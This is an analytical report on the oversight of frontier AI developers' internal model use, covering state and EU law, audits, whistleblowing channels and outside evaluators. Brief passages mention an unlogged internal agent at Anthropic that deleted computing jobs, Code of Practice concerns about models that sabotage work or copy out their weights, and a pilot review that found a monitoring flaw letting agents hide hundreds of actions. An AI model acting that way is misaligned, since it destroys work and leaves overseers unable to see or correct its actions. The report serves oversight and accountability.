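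The Office must restrict these summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and they are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027, the Office will publish an annual report on critical safety incidents, but SB 53 does not require it to include anything about the summaries. The law permits incident and whistleblower reports to be shared within government but does not mention the summaries, even though the Attorney General might need them to bring a case.

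Some of this secrecy is justified. Kwon and Casper accept that developers have legitimate trade secrets, and add that a powerful internal model is a valuable target for thieves and foreign governments. A summary describing weak controls would help both groups. But confidentiality is not a good reason to give the state so little detail, since regulators of banks, nuclear plants and medicines already handle comparable secrets.

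Late amendments to SB 53 removed a requirement that developers publicly disclose their internal-use risk assessments, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature. Developers must still publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model, but SB 53 defines deployment as making the model available to a third party, except when the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A developer could therefore let tens of thousands of contractors rate a model's answers, as Anthropic did on its feedback platforms, without having to publish a report on that model.

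### New York's final text

New York's governor signed the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on 19 December 2025 and on 27 March 2026 signed an amendment that rewrote it, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended act has the same thresholds and most of the same wording as California's law, but several of the differences give New York more control.

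A developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject in its framework, whereas California requires only a description of how it "approaches" each one. The stricter wording could make a vague framework harder to defend. Developers will send their summaries of internal-use risk to a new office in the Department of Financial Services every three months, unless the office agrees to another schedule. The office may share the summaries with other government bodies and must consider sending them to the Attorney General, who enforces the law.

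Large developers also have to register before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. They must renew the registration every two years and can face a penalty of $1,000 for each day they fail to file. The form covers the company's owners, offices and contacts but not its models. However, the state office can add reporting requirements by rule, so it could probably ask for a list of internal models without a new law. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable general power under SB 53.

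The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. A model used entirely in San Francisco might not be covered, though one employee working from Brooklyn could be enough to bring it under the Act.

### Whether the EU covers purely internal use

Lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers a model that its developer uses only internally. The answer matters because fines for providers of general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

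Matteo Pistillo argues in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) that the EU AI Act could apply to internal use. The Act covers providers "putting into service" AI systems, and its article on scope does not expressly exclude internal use. It also applies wherever the provider is based, so an American company whose staff used an internal system in Paris could be covered. Kwon and Casper, who draw on his work, add that the Act defines putting into service to include supplying a system for the provider's "own use".

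The Act treats systems and models separately. A coding agent, for example, is a system that includes tools and connections as well as the model that generates the text. The duties on systemic risk apply to general-purpose models, and the article on scope mentions those models only when a provider places them on the market, which could leave out models used only internally. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, helps to close this gap by treating a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Most internal models that do real work have tools and connections, so Kwon and Casper think most of them would be covered.

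But a recital guides interpretation and is not binding by itself, and this one also supports the opposite view. It says the duties should not apply when a provider uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer would rely on that exemption, but a regulator would point to the recital's next statement, that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties.

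The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, and systems built and used only for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think neither exemption would protect a company that uses an AI system to speed up its commercial model development. This seems right for a coding agent that staff use every day, but the first exemption more plausibly covers a model that a few researchers are still testing.

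The EU's voluntary Code of Practice addresses internal use more directly, although it cannot extend the Act. Delaney and colleagues quote its definition of "use", which includes use by the signatory itself. Signatories must protect against insider threats, including models that sabotage work or copy out their own weights. Signatories must also tell the AI Office how they have used a model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

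Kwon and Casper object that signatories owe these detailed reports only when they place a model on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, they expect the AI Office to receive mainly a high-level description of the company's safety procedures. That expectation is hard to reconcile with their reading of Recital 97, because if building a model into an internal system counts as placing it on the market, the detailed report should be due as well. Until the AI Office or a court settles the question, a developer can choose the interpretation that requires less disclosure.

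### Three gaps, tested on one model

Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in these laws: their scope is unclear, they assess models at fixed points while the models keep changing, and regulators lack the information to check what companies tell them. Suppose a developer's staff start using a new model in the first week of January. The company retrains the model every week on company code, then replaces it at the end of March without releasing it.

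Neither California nor New York defines "extensive" internal use, which Kwon and Casper consider a critical ambiguity. The developer could say that forty researchers trying out a model is not extensive use, and skip the review it would otherwise hold beforehand. But the ambiguity affects less than they suggest, because the word appears in only one of the ten subjects that a framework must cover. The duties to manage catastrophic risk from internal use and to send summaries apply even if the use is not extensive, so both would apply to this model. In the EU, the developer could argue that the model never left the research stage, and the regulator would have to show that staff were relying on it for real work.

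The weekly retraining is a more serious problem. By the end of March, the company has retrained the model about twelve times. If each round raised the model's score on a test of hacking ability by 2%, no single change would look important, but together they would raise the score by about 27%. Kwon and Casper warn that a company can call every step immaterial because it sets the criteria itself. The state laws are even weaker here than this criticism implies, because they only require companies to explain when a modified model needs a new transparency report, and those reports accompany a deployment. A company would not have to publish one for a model it keeps internal, however much it retrained the model.

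That leaves the quarterly summary, which could arrive at the end of March and be based on tests from January. In theory, the EU's Code is better because it requires companies to update their reports when a model's abilities change materially, for instance after it gains new tools. But the company still decides whether a change has "materially undermined" its earlier argument that the model was safe. Regulators could reduce the problem by requiring companies to compare each version with the last one they fully assessed rather than with the previous week's.

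The regulator might not learn that this model existed until the company had already replaced it. An internal model doesn't attract the complaints, outside research and press coverage that a public one does, and New York's register would list the company but not the model. Kwon and Casper call the problem circular, because an authority must already know about a system before it can ask the right questions. They find the clearest example in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from September 2025. The bill would let the Energy Department demand a developer's code, training data and model weights, but the department would first have to know whom to ask. The bill's ban on deploying a model without complying would apply only when the model left the company.

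Incident reports and whistleblowers can fill part of this gap. Kwon and Casper note that both tend to reveal failures, while regulators also need to know about normal use. In this example, an employee may be the only person who could tell California that the summary described January's model, not March's. Anthropic has a voluntary 30-day deadline for publishing an analysis of a significantly riskier internal model, so the public could learn about such a model sooner than the state would under SB 53.

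Kwon and Casper suggest several remedies without endorsing any of them. Legal duties could depend on what a model does, such as work the company relies on, or on how much computing power the company uses to run it. A test based on what the model does would track danger better but depend on the company's own account. A test based on computing power would be easier to check but could catch harmless models and miss dangerous ones. Their suggestion of an auditable record of modifications looks most useful for a model that changes every week, because a reviewer could see exactly which version staff were using on any date. The state would need experts who could interpret the record.

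### Independent audits in Illinois

Illinois is the first state to require an outside auditor to examine such records. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, but large developers do not have to publish a framework or hire an auditor until 2028.

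| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Summaries of internal-use risk | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agrees to | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agrees to |
| Registration of large developers | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
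| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty for breaking the framework | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The auditor must have access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents the developer has published. The developer may insist that the auditor read them on its premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking.

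An auditor would probably need to see the staff-use rules, although they are not on the list of materials. The audit report must assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether senior people have the authority to make employees and contractors carry out the framework. That would be hard to do properly without reading the access rules and checking some approvals and logs. An auditor might therefore be the first outsider with a legal right to see rules that the public cannot. The Act does not expressly give the auditor access to the models, and its audit provisions do not specify who decides what is reasonably necessary if the developer refuses a request.

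Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the audit as covering compliance with the Act's obligations. The statute's wording is narrower, referring to the requirements of "this Section", which contains the rules on frameworks, transparency reports and summaries. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, likewise describes an audit of the framework requirements. The rules on incident reporting and the anonymous channel for staff are in other sections, so an auditor could apparently approve a company without testing whether its channel works, unless the company's framework mentions the channel.

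The audit also tests compliance, not the quality of the framework. If the developer in the example had promised to reassess a model only after a change it considered material, the auditor might examine all twelve retrainings and find that the company had substantially complied. The auditor could still recommend a better rule, but the Act links recommendations to deviations from its requirements, and the auditor might find no deviations.

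The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as companies do in financial auditing, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has some reason to be lenient. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The state's emergency agency and the Attorney General also receive a redacted copy, and any access they request is subject to the same redactions. The auditor may therefore see evidence of a breach that the Attorney General, who enforces the law, does not.

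Audits could spread beyond Illinois. A bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would have the federal government license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers (DLA Piper, 2026). Licensing would make auditors answerable to someone other than their clients, which Illinois law does not do.

### The White House accord

In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, so the accord covers more of the industry than the published reporting policies do.

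A voluntary accord gives an auditor no legal right of access. The auditor could see a company's staff-use rules, logs or internal models only as far as its contract with that company allowed, and the company could end the arrangement if it disliked the findings. But if a signatory that is a frontier developer made a materially false public claim that an outside auditor had checked how it managed catastrophic risk from internal models, California's Attorney General could seek a penalty under SB 53.

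## How outsiders can judge the rules and the channels

The first audits under Illinois law are not due until 2028. Until then, most outsiders who want to judge a developer's staff rules and reporting channels have to rely on what the company publishes and on occasional outside reviews. Some of these sources provide much stronger evidence than others.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

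Suppose a developer claims that only researchers with individual approval can use its helpful-only model. The table shows how strongly five kinds of evidence would support this claim.

| Evidence, weakest first | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The company's answer to a survey | The company was willing to make the claim | Whether any written rule supports it |
| A published policy | What the company has promised, in words that staff can quote | Whether anyone follows it |
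| Published statistics | How many people had access, and how many breaches the company found | How many breaches it missed |
| A reviewer with access to internal material | Whether the approvals match the logs | Anything outside the material the reviewer saw |
| A test of the working system | Whether an unapproved account could open the model that day | Other routes to the model, and later changes |

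A survey answer ranks below a published policy because outsiders have no text to check the answer against. Employees can quote a published policy to their managers, and regulators can compare it with what happened. The ranking is only a rough guide because a careful review of six months of logs would prove more than a single test of a well-guarded route.

### The AI Safety Index

The broadest comparison of developers is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which was published in July and was still the newest edition on the institute's website in early December. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. In governance and accountability, the area that includes whistleblowing, Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind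 a C-. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, so the grades don't show how much whistleblowing counted toward them.

A separate score for the quality of each whistleblowing policy is more useful here. The Future of Life Institute scored each company from 0 to 10 on 29 items, most of them based on international standards and the EU Whistleblower Directive, and gave 0 wherever it found no information.

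| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels and who may use them | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Investigations | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Oversight of the reporting system | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Provisions specific to AI safety | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Overall | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

Alibaba Cloud and Mistral scored 0.5, and DeepSeek and Z.ai scored 0. The small differences among the top three mean very little. Google, for example, received 10 on all four AI safety items but only 9 for the category. Correcting this would raise its overall score to about 5.8 and put it first.

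Google's score also shows a weakness in the method, because a company can apparently score better by describing its policy in a survey than by publishing it. The Future of Life Institute gave Google 10 for protecting people who go to the media after other channels have failed, but gave OpenAI 5 and Anthropic 0. All three had claimed in late 2025 to protect outside disclosure broadly. OpenAI and Anthropic have published policies that anyone can compare with that claim. Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy, and the Institute lists the company's survey answers as its source.

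Some of the Index's marks are hard to reconcile with the policies. OpenAI received 0 for two-way anonymous communication, although its Integrity Line allows this. OpenAI received 10 for a separate channel for complaints about executives, but AIWI found no commitment in the policy to handle such complaints separately. Anyone who relies on the Index for a particular item should check the policy itself.

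Every company received 0 for measuring how well its channel works, for keeping secure case records and for having outsiders certify the system. A company may do all three privately, so the zeros are best read as "unknown". Meta's 2 for oversight came entirely from its training programme.

The Future of Life Institute also looks at how companies treat people who speak up. It considers Meta's policy reasonable but thinks Meta has undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Its standard for a healthy culture includes two years without a credible case of retaliation and an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. No developer appears to have published such a survey.

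### What companies answered about reporting

In the survey the Future of Life Institute published in November 2025, four companies answered the whistleblowing questions and Z.ai skipped them. All four said they protect people who report in good faith, but their other answers differed more.

| Question | OpenAI | xAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many of five listed kinds of concern does the policy cover? | Four | One | Five | Five |
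| How does it protect anonymous reporters? | Technical measures, plus confidentiality for people who give their names | No specified measures | Technical measures, plus confidentiality for people who give their names | Technical measures |
| Does it protect disclosure outside the company? | Broadly | Only to a competent regulator | Broadly | Broadly |
| What does it specify about retaliation? | Penalties | Nothing specific | Penalties and a procedure for complaints | Penalties and a procedure for complaints |

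OpenAI's answer left out one kind of concern, that the company is misleading outsiders about what its AI can do or saying one thing in public and doing another internally.

OpenAI's answer on outside disclosure was broader than its policy. The question gave regulators, accredited journalists and civil-society groups as examples of outside recipients, and OpenAI chose the option for full protection. But its note quoted only its protection for reports to government agencies, and its current policy lists media leaks as misconduct. Readers can see the difference because OpenAI added the note and published the policy. No one could check Google DeepMind's answer this way.

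### What companies answered about internal use

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute also asked three questions about internal deployment, including whether outside safety tests came before or after broad use by staff. One company said before, one said after, and one had completed only the tests for certain dangerous abilities beforehand. In the 2026 Index, the institute advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal use before broad deployment.

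OpenAI answered the other two questions by citing its Preparedness Framework, which required extra safeguards during development for models that reached, or were forecast to reach, the "Critical" capability level. OpenAI said it had no such model at the time. The answer did not cover what OpenAI required for less capable models, including whether staff needed approval to use a helpful-only version. Two other companies said they gave staff time-limited access to helpful-only models for legitimate research. Only one of them said it logged all internal use and kept the logs for at least 30 days.

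An earlier survey shows why such answers are weak evidence. In July 2025, Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, told the Future of Life Institute that it had every safeguard on the list, including live monitoring and a check of all internal use for abnormal activity. xAI said only that it kept logs for 30 days, and admitted that it had no formal risk management requirements for internal deployment. Z.ai may have had better controls, but xAI's admission is more credible than Z.ai's claim because a company gains nothing by inventing a weakness.

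The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies tell it and has to assume their official reports are truthful. It also depends on their cooperation. Five of the nine companies returned its 2026 survey. xAI did not return it, for the first time since the first edition.

### AIWI's campaign for published policies

AIWI wants developers to publish the policies themselves. Its Publish Your Policies campaign has more than 35 signatories, and on the campaign's page, AIWI's *AI Companies*, it rates six developers on three levels of transparency:

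- Level 0 requires only a basic statement, such as that a whistleblowing policy exists.
- Level 1 requires the full policy, including who it protects, how investigations work, how long they take, how to appeal and whether staff can enforce the company's promises.
- Level 2 requires evidence of how the system works in practice, such as the outcomes of reports, complaints of retaliation and the share of people who left the company after reporting.

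In mid-2026, all six companies met Level 0, only OpenAI met Level 1, and none met Level 2. The levels measure openness, not quality, so a company could reach Level 2 by publishing figures that showed widespread retaliation.

AIWI seems to apply Level 1 generously. OpenAI's policy has no appeals process and leaves unclear whether its promises are legally enforceable, and AIWI has criticised both gaps. Anthropic was still at Level 0 several months after it published its procedure for reporting breaches of the scaling policy. AIWI may consider that procedure too narrow to count, or may not have updated the rating.

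AIWI argues that developers have no good reason to keep their whistleblowing policies secret, because the policies contain no trade secrets and many companies in other industries already publish theirs. It cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% of which published statistics on whistleblowing cases. The argument is convincing for reporting policies but weaker for rules on access to internal models, since a detailed account of who has access to what would help a thief.

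### Indicators of insider threat

Delaney and colleagues suggest a way to report on access without publishing everything. They want developers to argue, with evidence, that the risk from insiders is acceptable, and they divide the evidence into means, motive and opportunity.

*Means* covers what an internal model adds to an insider's own abilities. A developer could test whether the model helps people with weapons-related tasks more than public models do, and whether it refuses clearly harmful requests from authorised staff. An insider would be less dangerous if the model added almost nothing, but Delaney and colleagues expect this kind of argument to weaken as models improve.

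For *motive*, the developer would describe its background checks for high-risk roles, report violations of security rules, malicious or not, and say how many people it had flagged as possible risks. For *opportunity*, it would report how many employees and contractors have each level of access, how many can use model versions with reduced filters, and whether it logs every interaction and looks for unusual patterns. It would also report the results of security tests in which someone plays a malicious insider, including an insider helped by a foreign intelligence service.

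Two of these indicators could easily mislead. Delaney and colleagues treat a low number of flagged people as evidence of safety, but a company that hardly looks will also flag very few. The other indicator is whether the company logs all interactions, and a developer that logs 99% of use would have to answer no, just like one that logs half. The missing 1% could also be the most dangerous part, as with the unlogged agent that deleted computing jobs at Anthropic. A better measure would be the share of use logged on each kind of system, with the most sensitive systems listed separately.

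Delaney and colleagues propose sending the insider-threat evidence to regulators in a confidential annex. A malicious employee who knew how the company vets people, what its monitors look for and who can approve access could plan how to evade those controls. For the same reason, companies seldom publish the results of penetration tests, in which hired attackers look for weaknesses.

Developers can justify keeping details secret more easily than totals. If a developer disclosed that between 50 and 100 people can use a helpful-only model, an attacker would learn little, but outsiders could see whether that number was growing. A confidential annex helps only if the regulator has the staff to assess it, as Delaney and colleagues recognise. They ask developers to explain any omissions, because readers otherwise can't tell whether a developer withheld a result or never ran the test.

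### Why a low number of reports can be a bad sign

Published statistics would be clearly better evidence than policies and survey answers, but the most obvious one, the number of staff reports, is also the easiest to misread. If nobody files a report in a year, there may have been no problems, or staff may have been afraid to report them, not known about the channel, or settled them informally. Thirty reports could be about thirty separate dangers or all about the same one.

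Evidence from other industries suggests that a high number of internal reports is often a good sign. AIWI cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed US companies. Companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits. This doesn't prove that the reports prevented the fines, because well-run companies may both encourage reporting and break fewer laws. But the finding is a good reason not to criticise a developer just for receiving many reports.

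Fear is a plausible explanation for low numbers of reports at AI developers. In interviews with current and former insiders, AIWI found that a large share did not know or understand their company's reporting system. One person in its anonymous survey felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedure. At least one former insider said that managers would automatically learn that an employee had attended training on internal whistleblowing. People who agree to talk to a whistleblower charity are unlikely to be typical employees, so these accounts are evidence of possible problems but not of how common they are.

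A count of reports is more useful when the company also publishes how many people could have reported, how many of them know about the channel, and what happened to those who used it. Even then, a trend can be ambiguous, since a falling share of anonymous reports might mean that staff trust the company more or that they no longer believe the hotline is anonymous.

### Estimating the breaches that nobody found

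A company with two ways of finding breaches can estimate how many it missed. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate fish populations, marking and releasing one catch and then checking what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose that monitoring finds 40 breaches of the staff-use rules in a year and staff report 10. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Five breaches appear in both groups. Staff therefore reported 5 of the 40 breaches that monitoring found, or one in eight. If they also reported one in eight of all breaches, their 10 reports imply a total of 80:

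40 × 10 / 5 = 80

The company knows about 45 separate breaches, because 40 + 10 − 5 = 45. It would therefore estimate that another 35 went unnoticed.

This works only if the two sources are independent, meaning that staff are just as likely to report a breach whether or not monitoring finds it. In practice, both sources tend to find the obvious cases. Suppose there were 200 breaches, of which 80 were conspicuous and 120 were well hidden. Monitoring finds half of the conspicuous ones (40) and staff report one in eight of them (10), so the expected overlap is 5. The company would calculate a total of 80 from the same figures and miss all 120 hidden breaches, which are probably the ones it most needs to know about.

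The sources can also influence each other, which changes the estimate even if the number of breaches stays the same. If security staff ask colleagues about an alert, those colleagues may file reports on breaches that monitoring has already found. Five such reports would raise the staff total to 15 and the overlap to 10, and the estimate would fall from 80 to 60. Employees may also not report breaches they assume the software has detected. If they skipped three of the original five shared cases, the staff total would fall to seven and the overlap to two, and the estimate would rise to 140.

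With so few cases, chance can also change the estimate a lot. An overlap of three would give an estimate of 133, and seven would give 57. Anonymous reports make the calculation harder, because the company may be unable to tell whether a vague report and an alert describe the same event.

In March 2026, OpenAI claimed that its monitor had caught everything its staff reported. In this extreme case, the formula gives a total equal to what the monitor found, which would mean the monitor had missed nothing.

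Planting test cases avoids part of this problem because the company knows how many it planted. If a security team stages 20 harmless breaches and monitoring finds 8, the detection rate is 40%. At that rate, the 40 real breaches found would imply a total of about 100. The estimate depends on how closely the staged breaches resemble real ones, so people who know how staff get around the rules should design them.

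### What a reviewer of a risk report can verify

Outside reviewers can check some claims that the public has to take on trust. For example, METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. Such a reviewer can ask for missing information and judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion and, with access to the full text, whether the redactions are reasonable. But the company still supplies much of the factual basis, including how staff use the models and what the logs contain.

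The same limit applies to reporting channels. METR could consider whether the information Anthropic provided about the use of its channel was plausible, but could not learn from that information how many employees had noticed a problem and kept quiet.

A reviewer may also miss whatever the company itself has overlooked. Someone could have read all of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, including the redacted passages, without discovering the gap in the company's biology classifiers. Finding it would have required a list of every route to the models and permission to test each one.

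### Design choices for internal audit

A company's own auditors could run such tests much more often than outsiders can. The Future of Life Institute recommends that Google DeepMind establish an independent audit and that Meta create a way to audit its safety framework. Whether internal audits work will depend mostly on how independent the auditors are, how often they audit and what they can access.

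Auditors should report to a committee of the board, which should also set their pay and decide any dismissal. At Anthropic, for example, they should not work for the Responsible Scaling Officer, whose decisions they would be checking. Delaney and colleagues want every risk report to include the strongest case against the company's own safety conclusions, and the auditors could write it.

How often outsiders should check depends on how quickly a control can fail. If a classifier stops working at a random time, an annual check will find the fault after six months on average, and a quarterly check after six weeks. An automatic test could run every day with little effort. Questions that need judgement, such as whether managers approve exceptions too easily, would suit a quarterly or annual review.

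Auditors need access to approvals, logs and records of staff reports, and permission to test the controls themselves. They should see staff reports with the names removed, because an employee who trusted Compliance may not want anyone else to know who she is. Outsiders benefit from an audit only if the company publishes the findings or lets someone independent read them.

### Embedded evaluators

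In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI developers, with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) supports the idea, arguing that tests of a finished model come too late to catch dangers from internal use. Such tests also don't show whether a company's monitors cover all of its models, or how the company responds to worrying behaviour. Apollo has an interest in the proposal because it has been working to become an embedded evaluator, but the incidents of 2026 support its argument.

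Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings don't affect the company's decisions. Apollo proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims. This approach would suit staff rules well. To check the claim about the helpful-only model, an evaluator could list everyone who used it last month and ask to see each person's approval.

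Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI so far. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, it announced on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR may publicly question them without revealing the redacted content.

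METR has the highest of three tiers of access. Evaluators in the middle tier have less access but similar publication rights. Those in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August report under the lowest tier's terms. An evaluator's tier therefore affects how much its silence on a point should reassure readers.

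Even METR has no access to customer data, model architecture or legally privileged information. The exclusion of privileged information could matter a great deal for reporting channels, because a company whose lawyers handle a staff complaint may be able to claim privilege over the records. An evaluator might then never see how the investigation went. AIWI raised a related concern about OpenAI, whose policy gives no assurance that the company won't claim privilege over discussions of reports and investigations.

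Staff may also tell evaluators things they would not put in a formal report. Anthropic encourages employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The day before the announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, but it is unclear whether Anthropic agreed to these. The law may not protect what an employee tells METR, because California's SB 53 does not list outside evaluators among the people who can receive protected reports.

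Anthropic and OpenAI both choose who evaluates them. Reuters reported that both wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, though one person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. An evaluator that wants to keep working inside a company has some reason to avoid a public dispute with it. METR's right to object to redactions reduces this problem, but the company still decides whom to invite back.

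OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, among them Apollo, METR and the research company Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention the pledge. Mowshowitz hopes this first phase will lead to something stronger.

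### A test of OpenAI's monitoring

OpenAI had already allowed a more limited test, which provides some of the strongest public evidence about any internal control. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI control, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. The researchers had access to code, documents and some technical staff, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Someone accompanied them on site, and their OpenAI-issued devices never left the premises.

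They found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. Staff would probably have struggled to notice those actions too, so OpenAI was unlikely to find this weakness by comparing its monitor with staff reports.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose the redactions, a clearly worse arrangement than METR's later terms at Anthropic. The weaknesses they found are well established. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that they had not verified this.

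Nobody appears to have published a similar test of a reporting channel. An evaluator could run one by submitting a harmless practice report, with a board member's agreement, then recording who replied, how long the reply took and whether anyone tried to identify the sender.

### Ten questions for OpenAI and Anthropic

The checklist below applies these standards to both companies. "Documented" means outsiders can read the commitment in a published policy or the finding in an independent account. "Claimed" means the evidence is the company's own description of its practice or plans. "Unknown" means the public material doesn't answer the question, though the company may have a good answer it hasn't published.

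| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Do written rules state who may use internal models, and for what? | Unknown | Claimed, in security plans it calls non-binding |
| How much internal use does the company log and review? | Claimed in part, with a number of monitored sessions but no share of all use | Claimed, with detailed shares for review |
| May contractors use the reporting channel? | Documented, though some must go to their employer first | Documented, on the Future of Life Institute's reading of the policy |
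| Can investigators and an anonymous reporter exchange messages? | Documented | Documented, on the Future of Life Institute's reading of the policy |
| Is there a deadline for a reply? | Documented for misconduct, unknown for safety concerns | Unknown beyond "promptly" |
| Can a report about a senior decision-maker reach someone independent? | Claimed in a survey | Documented for the Responsible Scaling Officer, who may still receive the report |
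| Can the reporter appeal? | Unknown | Unknown |
| Does the company check for retaliation after a case closes? | Documented as a possible check after 30 to 45 days, for some cases | Unknown |
| How many reports does it receive, and what happens to them? | Unknown | Unknown |
| Has an outsider tested the controls on internal use? | Documented, with repairs only claimed | Claimed |

Most of the documented answers concern reporting channels. The answers on who may use internal models, and how closely the company watches them, come mainly from company statements. The one exception is the outside test at OpenAI, which found serious weaknesses.

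Adding up the checklist answers doesn't give a fair score, because some questions matter more than others. A contractor might care most about whether she can use the channel, while a regulator might give more weight to logging and outside tests. Either could ask the company about the unknown items. Anthropic should be able to answer the question about the number and outcome of reports fairly easily, because its board already receives quarterly updates on them.
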